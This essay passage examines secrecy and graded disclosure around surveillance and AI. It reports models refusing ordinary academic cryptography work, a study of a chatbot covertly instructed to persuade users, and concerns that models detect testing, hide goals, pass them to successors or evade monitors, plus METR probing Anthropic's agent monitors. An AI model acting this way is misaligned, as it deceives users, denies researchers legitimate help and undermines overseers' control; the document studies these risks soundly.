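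The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April, while the newspaper was investigating, until she could be sure they complied with the law. It was unclear how far rules written for the police applied to the cameras, because a private group owned them. The American Civil Liberties Union called for an end to the practice, but some council members responded by proposing an ordinance that would allow live facial recognition under certain conditions.

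Three days before the article appeared, ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Project NOLA's cameras helped the state police look for them, which also gave the technology's supporters an argument. Residents who wanted the men caught could reasonably have approved of the cameras while objecting to the secrecy. One would expect this from Myrick's experiments, in which success mattered more to people than secrecy.

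The public record consists mainly of official decisions, complaints and arguments, and doesn't show whether residents trusted the police less. Project NOLA depends on homes and businesses that agree to host its cameras, so if many hosts had withdrawn after the article, that would suggest exposure had made people less willing to contribute to a shared effort. Researchers could also look at whether people reported fewer crimes, although crime reports change for many other reasons.

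### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden aim

Experimenters can study covert AI use more carefully than journalists can, because they know exactly whom the AI has tried to influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks they assigned 3,160 people at random to three groups:

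- The covert group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A control group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert chatbot moved support for a $1,500 monthly basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure combining three questions detected a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open one.

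The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, usually for a sentence or two, and 40% of the covert group never saw the subject mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added features to the platform to encourage talk about the economy.

In an earlier pilot, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly promoted the benefits of social media. The effect was about five times as large as that of the covert persuasion on basic income, although it had faded by the end of the study. Covert persuasion can therefore work better when people are already discussing the subject, as they were on r/changemyview. Members of that forum knew that someone was trying to persuade them but not that it was an AI, whereas the pilot told participants they were talking to an AI and hid its purpose.

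Velez and colleagues measured trust in the chatbot at the end of the eight weeks and found no significant difference between the covert group and the others. However, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Their use didn't fall measurably during the experiment, but they were paid to hold ten conversations a week, so this is weak evidence of what they would have done without pay.

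The people who gave these answers had at most noticed something odd. Velez and colleagues report no measure of trust taken after participants learned what the chatbot had been doing. They had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later to see whether the changes in opinion lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Participants had agreed at the start that they might see persuasive material, so being told what the chatbot was doing would probably have been less of a shock than the Reddit announcement.

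A follow-up could tell a random half of each group what the covert chatbot had been doing, then measure everyone's trust in that chatbot, in other AI products and in strangers online. It should also track whether people kept using the chatbot once the payments stopped. These questions have received little attention. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion examines whether opinions change rather than whether people regard the practice as legitimate.

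### Harm to the deceived and harm to trust

Covert AI use can harm the people it deceives even if they never find out. A Reddit member may have changed a sincere opinion because of an experience that never happened. A defendant in New Orleans can't challenge a facial recognition match that police leave out of their report. These harms depend on what the AI did, and they were probably small in the chatbot experiment, where it did very little.

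Once the deception comes out, it can also damage the trust of people the AI never contacted. Members of r/changemyview who can't tell which comments came from AI now have a reason to doubt any of them, even a real survivor's account. Book buyers on Amazon face a similar problem. Uncertainty spreads this way in a chilling effect too, but covert AI use makes people wary of each other, as East Germans had reason to be when the Stasi recruited their friends.

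Who loses users' trust probably depends on what the users believed beforehand. The participants in the chatbot experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, so discovering its hidden aim should mainly damage their trust in chatbots and the companies behind them. Reddit members thought they were talking to people. Many of them may think no worse of AI models, which argued fairly well, but become less willing to confide in strangers or believe them.

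## Disclosing that a capability exists without revealing how it works

An institution can avoid keeping a deep secret without publishing everything it knows. Graded disclosure, which puts the publicity tests into practice, means telling different audiences different amounts. A full version has five steps:

1. Announce that the capability exists.
2. Publish the rules for using it.
3. Give the details to cleared overseers.
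4. Set a date for fuller release.
5. Let an outside body verify the claims.

Some of the best arguments for graded disclosure come from people who wanted to protect secrets. In 1997 a bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded unanimously that secrecy is a form of government regulation. It accepted that some secrecy is necessary, such as about weapons design, but argued that the government would protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall. Moynihan reported that officials were creating about 400,000 new secrets a year at the Top Secret level alone, meant for information whose release would do "exceptionally grave damage". People who handle that many secrets are unlikely to believe that each one matters. The commission wanted a law setting out what officials may keep secret, but Congress never passed one.

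Graded disclosure does little to reduce resentment, because none of the five steps lets anyone use the technology. Announcing a capability may even create resentment among people who didn't know it existed.

### Announcing that the capability exists

Learning that a capability exists can greatly help a rival, who no longer has to fear spending years on a dead end. After Hiroshima, no government had to wonder whether an atomic bomb would work. An announcement reveals less if rivals already expect the capability or if several groups have developed it independently.

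In return, the institution turns a deep secret into a shallow one, so people should feel less betrayed if the details leak. But it has to announce the capability before someone else does. The British government first acknowledged that its intelligence agencies hack into computers in February 2015, when it published a draft code of practice for doing so. By then Snowden's documents had revealed the hacking and campaigners had sued. The late admission still let Parliament debate the practice and regulate it in the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, and the agencies didn't have to give it up.

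A vague announcement can itself do harm, because people who learn only that something dangerous exists will guess at the rest, and experts will search official documents for clues.

### Publishing the rules but not the cases

In *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015), the legal scholar Dakota Rudesill distinguishes secret law from secret facts. A government may need to hide where its agents are. If it also hides the rules they work under, citizens can't tell whether the agents are obeying the law, and can't vote to change it. Rudesill would allow secret law under certain conditions. Officials should tell the public whenever they create secret law. It should normally expire and become public on a set date, and every member of Congress should be able to read it.

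Adversaries can learn an agency's limits from its published rules. If an agency announces that it never searches a certain kind of record, criminals will use that kind. This drawback is usually small compared with the suspicion that published rules can remove. Published rules also give people some control, since people can campaign to change them.

The US government's process for software flaws follows this pattern fairly closely. When an agency such as the NSA discovers an unknown flaw in a widely used program, it can tell the manufacturer so the flaw gets fixed, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a board of officials from several agencies weighs the two options, and must review the decision every year if it keeps a flaw secret. In 2017 the White House published the charter, which includes the board's criteria, but the list of flaws is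 not public. Campaigners had already obtained parts of an earlier version of the charter through a lawsuit.

Even so, the government publishes little about its decisions. It reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but not how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the proportion. The charter also exempts some flaws that agencies obtain under agreements with contractors or foreign partners. The NSA runs the board's secretariat, although it is one of the main users of undisclosed flaws. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) considers the process biased.

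Publishing a rule does not tell the public what it allows if officials interpret it in secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which anyone could read, let the government demand records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 a secret court accepted that the phone records of nearly all Americans were relevant. Readers of the law could not have guessed this, and they learned of it from Snowden's leaks.

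The 2026 framework for testing AI models reverses the software process, because the public knows about some of the government's decisions, such as the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, but officials have refused to release the rules behind them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and can't explain why officials keep it quiet, although he thinks their cooperation with the companies has been sensible.

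Officials have good reason to hide part of such a framework, because companies that knew the exact test questions could train their models to pass. But officials could still say which dangers they test for, who makes the decision, how long it may take and whether a company can appeal, just as schools publish a syllabus without publishing the exam. Foreign governments would learn little from this that they couldn't guess.

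### Giving the details to cleared overseers

An adversary learns nothing from this step if overseers keep the secret, but each additional person who knows it could leak it. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year (an invented figure). The yearly risk is then about 0.8% for the eight congressional leaders whom presidents tell about the most sensitive covert operations, 4% for 40 committee members, and 41% for all 535 members of Congress. This is a weaker objection to Rudesill's demand for full access than it seems, because the demand concerns law, and a leaked rule usually does much less harm than a leaked operation. Congress could reasonably give every member access to the rules and share operational details only with a committee.

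Oversight should reduce suspicion because citizens no longer have to take the institution's word for everything. It works badly, as Sagar warned, when overseers know something is wrong and can't say so. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew how the government was interpreting Section 215. In 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining why. Two years later, people learned about the phone records, and also that some of their representatives had known.

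Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes this kind of oversight harder. Intelligence agencies are already a black box to the public, and using AI puts a second black box inside the first, because even the officials in charge may not know why a system reached its conclusion. The agency may then be unable to explain to a committee why it treated someone as a threat. Few legislators or judges have the technical knowledge to press further, and AI may lead officials to act faster than overseers can follow.

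Deeks has suggested regulating the riskiest uses in the way Congress regulates covert action, where the president must approve an operation in writing and report it to the intelligence committees. This would at least make one person responsible, but it wouldn't explain the system's reasoning, so the committees would need other evidence, such as error rates, test results and records of how often staff overruled the system. Legislators can ask how many aircraft a radar missed without understanding its electronics, though the comparison is weaker for AI models that can detect when they are being tested.

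The second black box matters less when people can check the AI's output directly. Experts can check each line of a mathematical proof without knowing how the model found it. But if a model labels a traveller as dangerous, an overseer may have nothing to check the label against.

### Setting a date for fuller release

If a date is set for full disclosure, adversaries know how long the secret will remain useful, and they eventually learn everything. The main benefit of setting a date is that people are less likely to feel betrayed, because they have less reason to see the delay as a cover-up when they know the details will be released.

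Long delays lose much of this benefit. If a secret has a 5% chance of exposure each year, it has a 23% chance of exposure within five years and a 72% chance within 25. Since 1995, the United States has set 25 years as the age for automatically declassifying records, with exceptions. At that rate of exposure, the public would learn about most secrets from a leak before the government released them.

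Secrecy is usually much shorter in computer security. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and publish after a fixed period, so that users can install a repair before attackers learn the details. The deadline matters because without one the manufacturer may never repair the flaw. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that this period is typically a few months for ordinary software and longer for flaws in hardware or technical standards.

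Disclosure dates fail when officials can extend them indefinitely without giving a reason. The NSA used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told the company only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tools. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tools in April. Many organisations still hadn't installed the patch in May, when criminals used the flaw in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. An annual review is better than none, but a disclosure date protects people only if the agency needs outside approval to move it.

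### Letting outsiders verify the claims

Outsiders suspect companies of exaggerating their capabilities and governments of understating theirs. An inspector can verify what exists, but giving the inspector full access creates another possible leak. In one case, Google avoided that risk with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true.

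Babbush and colleagues had designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin. Their design would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. They wanted people to know that the danger was closer but not how to carry out the attack. Their proof worked as follows:

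- They fixed their secret design by publishing a digital fingerprint of it, which would change if they altered anything.
- A program used the design itself to generate 9,000 random test problems. Changing the design would also change the problems, so they couldn't build it around easy ones.
- The program checked that the design solved the problems, and a second tool produced a short proof that the check had really taken place.
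- Anyone can verify that proof without seeing the design.

A design that failed on 1% of problems would have less than one chance in a trillion trillion trillion of passing all 9,000. A design that failed on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, so someone who kept making small changes and trying again could eventually get it to pass. That wouldn't matter here, because the attack only needs the design to work on most problems.

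The proof did reveal two techniques used in the method. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge this but note that both are common in recent work on the subject. A more important limit is that a proof covers only the claim put into it. This one covers the main component of the attack, but it does not show when anyone will build a computer that could run the attack.

No comparable proof exists for a claim such as "this model is safe to release", so people have to test the model. Testing reduces suspicion only if the public trusts the testers more than the institution whose claim they are checking. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill to test the most advanced models. But the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so the public may wonder which job influenced its verdict.

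### How public registers of government AI perform

Several governments have tried a routine version of the first two steps by publishing lists of the AI systems they use. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, first counting features such as who developed each system, then coding the descriptions by hand using a framework for how an algorithm, an agency's procedures and staff judgement fit together. One author did the first round of coding and the others reviewed it. They did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations.

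About 86% of the systems in the register are for internal use, such as summarising documents. About 21% use personal information, and 24% of entries don't specify what data the system uses. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system or spot its mistakes, and many don't mention that it could make mistakes. Das and colleagues conclude that the register shows people which tools the government has but doesn't help them challenge a decision.

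Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register. Some of the rest may not use AI, and others may not have reported it, but a reader can't tell which. Requiring every body to file an entry, even if it is "none", would remove much of this doubt.

Britain asks for more detail about each use of AI than the United States does, but it has received fewer entries. It launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but by January 2025 those departments and other public bodies had published only 33 records. The United States listed more than 1,700 uses in its 2024 inventory. These totals don't show which government uses more AI or is more honest about it, because the two countries have different criteria for what to list.

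The largest gaps are deliberate. The British standard exempts national security, and departments can also omit details they could withhold under freedom-of-information law. The American inventory leaves out the intelligence agencies, most of the Defense Department's uses, and national security systems elsewhere in government. In October 2024 the Biden administration told security agencies to list their high-impact uses too, but for the National Security Adviser rather than the public. Canada's register includes some systems from National Defence and the border agency, among them a tool for flagging high-risk travellers that draws on 28 banks of personal data. This suggests that governments can safely name at least some security systems.

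An agency that can't name an AI system could still publish how many systems it has left out of its public disclosures and who approved the exemptions. An adversary might learn something from a sudden rise in the number, but not much. Without that number, people can't tell an agency with no secret AI from one with a great deal, so they may reasonably suspect both.

The Canadian study did not ask members of the public whether the register changed their trust in the government. Registers also depend on honest reporting, and the New Orleans police did not report honestly about Project NOLA.

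### The cryptographic weaknesses found by AI

Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and most other internet traffic, so a weakness in it is a difficult secret to handle. Anthropic faced an easier case in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that the company's model found on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them.

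The later discoveries did affect systems in use. By VandeHei's account, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been talking privately with the Trump administration since the summer. On December 2 the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. Together with the reporting around it, the statement gives a fairly clear picture of who knew what:

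| Audience | What they were told |
|---|---|
| US government | The weaknesses themselves, which the companies say they reported promptly |
| Some other technology companies, including Cloudflare | A briefing that they can't fully share |
| The public | Each company separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat, and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards |
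| The public, about the response | Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 |
| Nobody outside the restricted group | The algorithms affected, the methods and the exact dates of discovery |

This covers the first step of graded disclosure well and part of the third. It also gives people something to do, since organisations can adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Such practical advice is probably the best protection against a loss of control, and early American statements about fallout did not include it.

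The announcement went badly at first, mainly because several institutions spoke at once. The joint government notice denied any "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA's separate advisory warned of "a significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Both can be true if the danger is serious but not yet here, but readers had to work that out for themselves. Anthropic had also published an unrelated theoretical attack on the new standards two days earlier, and many people confused it with the announced capability. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even security experts struggled to judge the danger, and that an official felt obliged to say people needn't hoard food. Bitcoin plunged, which shows how quickly people act on partial information, although its price doesn't measure morale and rumours about other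 AI results were circulating in the same week.

The secret also leaked through the advice. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, describe NSA guidance telling operators of sensitive systems to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites. Soghoian recounts that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the flagged methods that the discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier then said a reliable source had told him that one of these curves was "broken", in cryptographers' specialised sense of the word. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed this.

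The companies and the government could have disclosed more. These are the main possibilities, from safest to riskiest:

| Possible addition | What attackers might learn | What the public would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Who will decide on further release, and by what date | Nothing about the mathematics | Someone to hold responsible for delay |
| How many independent cryptographers have checked the findings | Nothing, if their names stay secret | Assurance that nobody is exaggerating or understating |
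| The month each company told the government | Perhaps how strong a model the search needed | A way to judge whether officials acted quickly |
| Whether the attack needs a quantum computer | What kind of method to look for | A better idea of how soon the danger could arrive |
| The names of the affected algorithms | Where to look | Knowledge of what to replace first |

The first two should have been in the statement, and the third probably should have been too. Deciding whether to give names is harder. Confirming one would let attackers know where a search will succeed, and two companies have already shown that an AI model can make the discovery. But skilled attackers can interpret the NSA's guidance as well as Valsorda can, while a hospital's computer staff probably can't. As outside guesses become more accurate, withholding the names increasingly keeps them from the people who need them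 most.

Outsiders could also check a claimed attack without seeing the method. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can check whether it recovers the secret keys. Outsiders could create new keys and ask the company to break them. This wouldn't work for an attack that is still too slow to run, as this one may be. For such attacks Green suggests computer-checked proofs, though experts, such as a few cleared academics, would still have to confirm that the proof is about the right claim.

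Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question no mathematical test can answer. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, and the agency employs a great many mathematicians. If it had been using them for years, the public would be learning about a covert use as well as a new danger. The agency could answer the congressional intelligence committees in private, and the committees could tell the public that they had received an answer and whether it satisfied them. That would reveal little to an adversary, although Wyden's experience shows that this arrangement relies heavily on the committees being free to say when they are not satisfied.

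The second step, publishing the rules, is the one most clearly missing. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this kind of research. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused it, and that new rules could require security clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputes the reports that it asked for a pause. The public still can't find out whether the government has told private researchers to stop working, even though that isn't a technical detail that could help an attacker.

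The cryptographer Paul Grubbs writes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that AI models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic work that they would have helped with weeks earlier. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that restrictions could stifle independent research. His complaint is a rare example of resentment from people who had a capability and lost it. The refusals could also hinder verification, because the academics affected are the people best placed to check claims by the companies and the NSA.

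## Disclosure rules for AI models used only inside companies

Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing models that nobody outside the companies could use. Most AI rules require little of companies for such models, because the main duties begin when a company offers a model to other people. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without releasing it. It now includes some of the most consequential uses of AI, such as helping to design later models.

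### Why most rules begin at release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) compares how the European Union, California, New York and a proposed US federal law treat internal deployment. Kwon and Casper trace regulation's focus on release to the way governments regulate ordinary products. A toaster, for example, can start a fire in a customer's home only after it is sold, so it makes sense to attach the duties to the sale.

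Even when an AI model is used only inside a company, staff can give it access to private code and user data, let it start training runs, and connect it to other models. Companies often do their own research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

Some rules don't cover internal use because of how they define their terms. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid companies from deploying a model that doesn't comply with it, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A company could use a very capable model internally for years without triggering the ban.

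It is also hard to decide when to assess an internal model. Released models come in versions that an assessor can test, but staff can keep changing an internal model without ever declaring a new version. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to more tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to count under the company's own criteria.

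Outsiders' lack of information is probably the hardest gap to close. Users complain about a model once it is on sale, researchers test it and competitors study it, but none of them can observe a model that stays inside a company. A law can let officials demand the code, but only if they know the model exists.

Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit detailed plans before running a trial. The comparison makes overseeing AI models look a little easier than it is, because a nuclear inspector knows which readings to check and nobody has an equally settled list for an AI model.

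### What California, New York and the EU require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In Europe, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

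| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A large developer assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of a model | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | A company places a model on the market, which may include some internal use |
| Content | A summary of the assessment | The same | A detailed report on the model, its risks and its uses |
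| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | Before the model goes on the market |
| Public or confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential, with public summaries "as necessary" |
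| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle serious safety risks | No provision | The EU's general whistleblower directive applies |

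In both state laws, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish a framework on how they manage such risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around its overseers. This is a form of graded disclosure, since the public sees the company's rules while the regulator sees summaries of how those rules work in practice. A company that blacks out part of a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

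New York has done more about the information gap. Large developers must register with the state every two years, and the New York office will publish a list of them. Officials will then know which companies to question, but not which models those companies are using. The office may share internal-use summaries with other agencies, whereas SB 53 mentions sharing only incident reports and employees' reports. The office can also consider new publication requirements without a new law.

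Both laws have weak points. The published framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check them. The computing threshold could also miss important models, because more efficient training lets a company build a stronger model with fewer operations. California's Department of Technology must review the definition that sets this threshold every year from 2027. The fines are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue.

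It is unclear how far the EU AI Act's duties apply to a model that never goes on sale. The duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this includes building the model into a system that the company puts into service. An exemption for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones.

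Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most internal use of such models. But they expect regulators to see only a company's general safety framework for them, because the code requires the detailed report only for models placed on the market. These views seem hard to reconcile, since if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. A court may eventually have to resolve this.

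Even on the narrower reading, a company's report on a product should give the European AI Office a rough idea of its unreleased successor. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), requires companies to describe how they have used a new model to develop, oversee or test other models. They must also outline their plans for the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. The public may not see this information, because the full *Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies to publish only summarised versions, and only where necessary.

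The EU's incident rules apply throughout a model's life, including before release. A company has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These deadlines are stricter than California's, but companies would still be reporting harm that has already happened.

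### What companies could disclose

These rules give companies little guidance on what to tell the public about internal models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the problem in an April 2025 report. It proposed regular reports and either outside evaluations or oversight bodies, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Outside reviewers would see the details, and the public would learn only what those reviewers published.

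Charnock and colleagues thought that such proposals were too vague about what the reports should contain, so in April 2026 they suggested 15 specific items. Their proposal also covers models that are on sale, if the company uses them for sensitive internal work such as AI research or producing training data. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting a model's most important use by selling a version of it.

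The table groups the items from Charnock and colleagues by topic. They leave the final division between public and private information to the companies for now, so the columns follow the suggestions in their paper.

| Topic | What the public would see | What only regulators or trusted reviewers would see |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores, broad differences from public models and, after a short delay, how the models are related | The relationship between models before then, and exact figures for computing power |
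| Use | General kinds of task, such as coding or producing training data | Which parts of the training process use the model, and how long it works unsupervised |
| Safeguards | How the company trains the model to behave, and a general account of monitoring | How particular monitors work, and the weaknesses that tests found |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, how staff can report problems, and how often the company reviews its rules | Which employees have access, and the details of audits |

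If companies won't publish everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with these items:

- Which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond.
- How its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models.
- What safeguards it has for internal models.
- What share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The second item would probably do most against suspicion, because it would tell people how large the internal-public gap is, meaning the difference between the best model a company uses and the best it offers the public. The fourth says more about control. If the share of changes that people review fell from 80% to 20% over a year, anyone could understand what was happening, whereas a page of test scores would mean little to most readers. (These figures are invented.)

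Disclosure also has drawbacks. If a company announced that far more of its computing power was going to internal models, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Descriptions of a monitoring system could help attackers, or a misaligned model, to evade it. Companies might also search less thoroughly for problems if they had to publish whatever they found. Charnock and colleagues think that summaries and confidential reports can address most of these problems, but they acknowledge that companies would still fear what a regulator might do with bad news, even if it were reported confidentially.

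Under the proposal, companies would issue a new report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. Tying reports to product releases instead would miss work that never leads to a particular product, though it would be easier for companies.

Outsiders cannot easily check what a company reports about models that only its staff can use. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive on the company's own lengthy reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

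Outside inspection can help find flaws in companies' safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of the AI testing organisation METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR has since examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies will therefore sometimes allow outside inspection, but these arrangements were voluntary, so they are not evidence that companies comply with the law.

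### Should companies release models before using them for research?

Rules that take effect when a model is released could make companies less willing to release models. The mid-2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among measures that could delay public access while a company keeps using its models. Under the two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a company that gives a model to a few selected partners for their own use has deployed it and must publish a report. A company that keeps the model entirely to itself does not have to publish that report.

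The essay argues for a small gap partly because a model with the wrong goals, if a company lets it do AI research, could pass those goals on to a more capable successor. Checking the successor just before its public release may be too late, because by then it may be able to hide its goals or influence the decision. The essay therefore proposes checking a model before it starts doing research. If a model is close to automating AI research altogether, companies should ideally release it to the public first, according to a footnote.

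*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block internal use as well as releases. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.

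Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day version of this waiting period, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström considers it far too short and says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of the offer makes him nearly speechless.

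Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more positive. In his group's forecasting model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland would prefer a longer wait.

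On December 2 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed an amendment in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) that would require public access during the waiting period. No company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days.

The history of Mythos shows how much the proposals differ. Suppose its training ended on February 24, when Anthropic began using it internally, and treat Fable, released on June 9, as its public version, as Patel does. These are the earliest dates on which Mythos could have helped to build a successor:

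- March 10 under the 14-day wait.
- Between April 25 and May 25 under a wait of 60 to 90 days.
- September 7 under Patel's rule, or September 26 if the clock stopped while the government had Fable withdrawn.

Patel's rule would have kept Mythos out of AI research for more than six months, much longer than the rule's name suggests, because most of the delay comes before release. The rule is meant to encourage companies to shorten this delay by releasing models sooner.

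Patel expects the gap to widen if governments do nothing. If models start improving twice as fast, a three-month delay will represent as much progress as six months did before. Releasing a model also takes a lot of work that contributes nothing to AI research, such as building filters, designing products and consulting lawyers. A company that expects to reach superintelligence may decide that sales of its current model aren't worth the trouble.

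### Misuse, help to rivals and rushed safeguards

The most obvious objection to Patel's rule is that criminals could use the models. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous inside the company, building its successor. He also argues that a company must solve all the problems of public release anyway before it can trust a model with AI research.

This last claim goes too far, because some risks depend mainly on the number of users. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attempts to get dangerous help. If employees make 100 attempts a year, the filter will probably stop them all, but if outsiders make 100,000, about 100 will get through. A company could therefore have good reason to withhold a model that its own vetted staff can use fairly safely. But Patel's argument works well when the company can't control the model itself. Some employees told Mills that this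 is the case with unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Delaying public release probably reduces misuse at first, but *Beware delaying public deployment* finds the effect over one to five years less clear, because release also lets more people learn about the risks and prepare defences. Another option is to deliberately keep public models far behind internal ones, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. The essay argues that this is expensive and fragile, since society would be badly prepared if public models later improved all at once.

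Release can also help rivals, and the essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback. Competitors could use a public model for their own AI research, or train cheaper models on its answers. Both writers suggest making public models refuse to help with advanced AI research. This would work better against direct help than against copying, because a rival can learn from a model's answers on ordinary subjects. It would also deny the public the ability that matters most inside the company.

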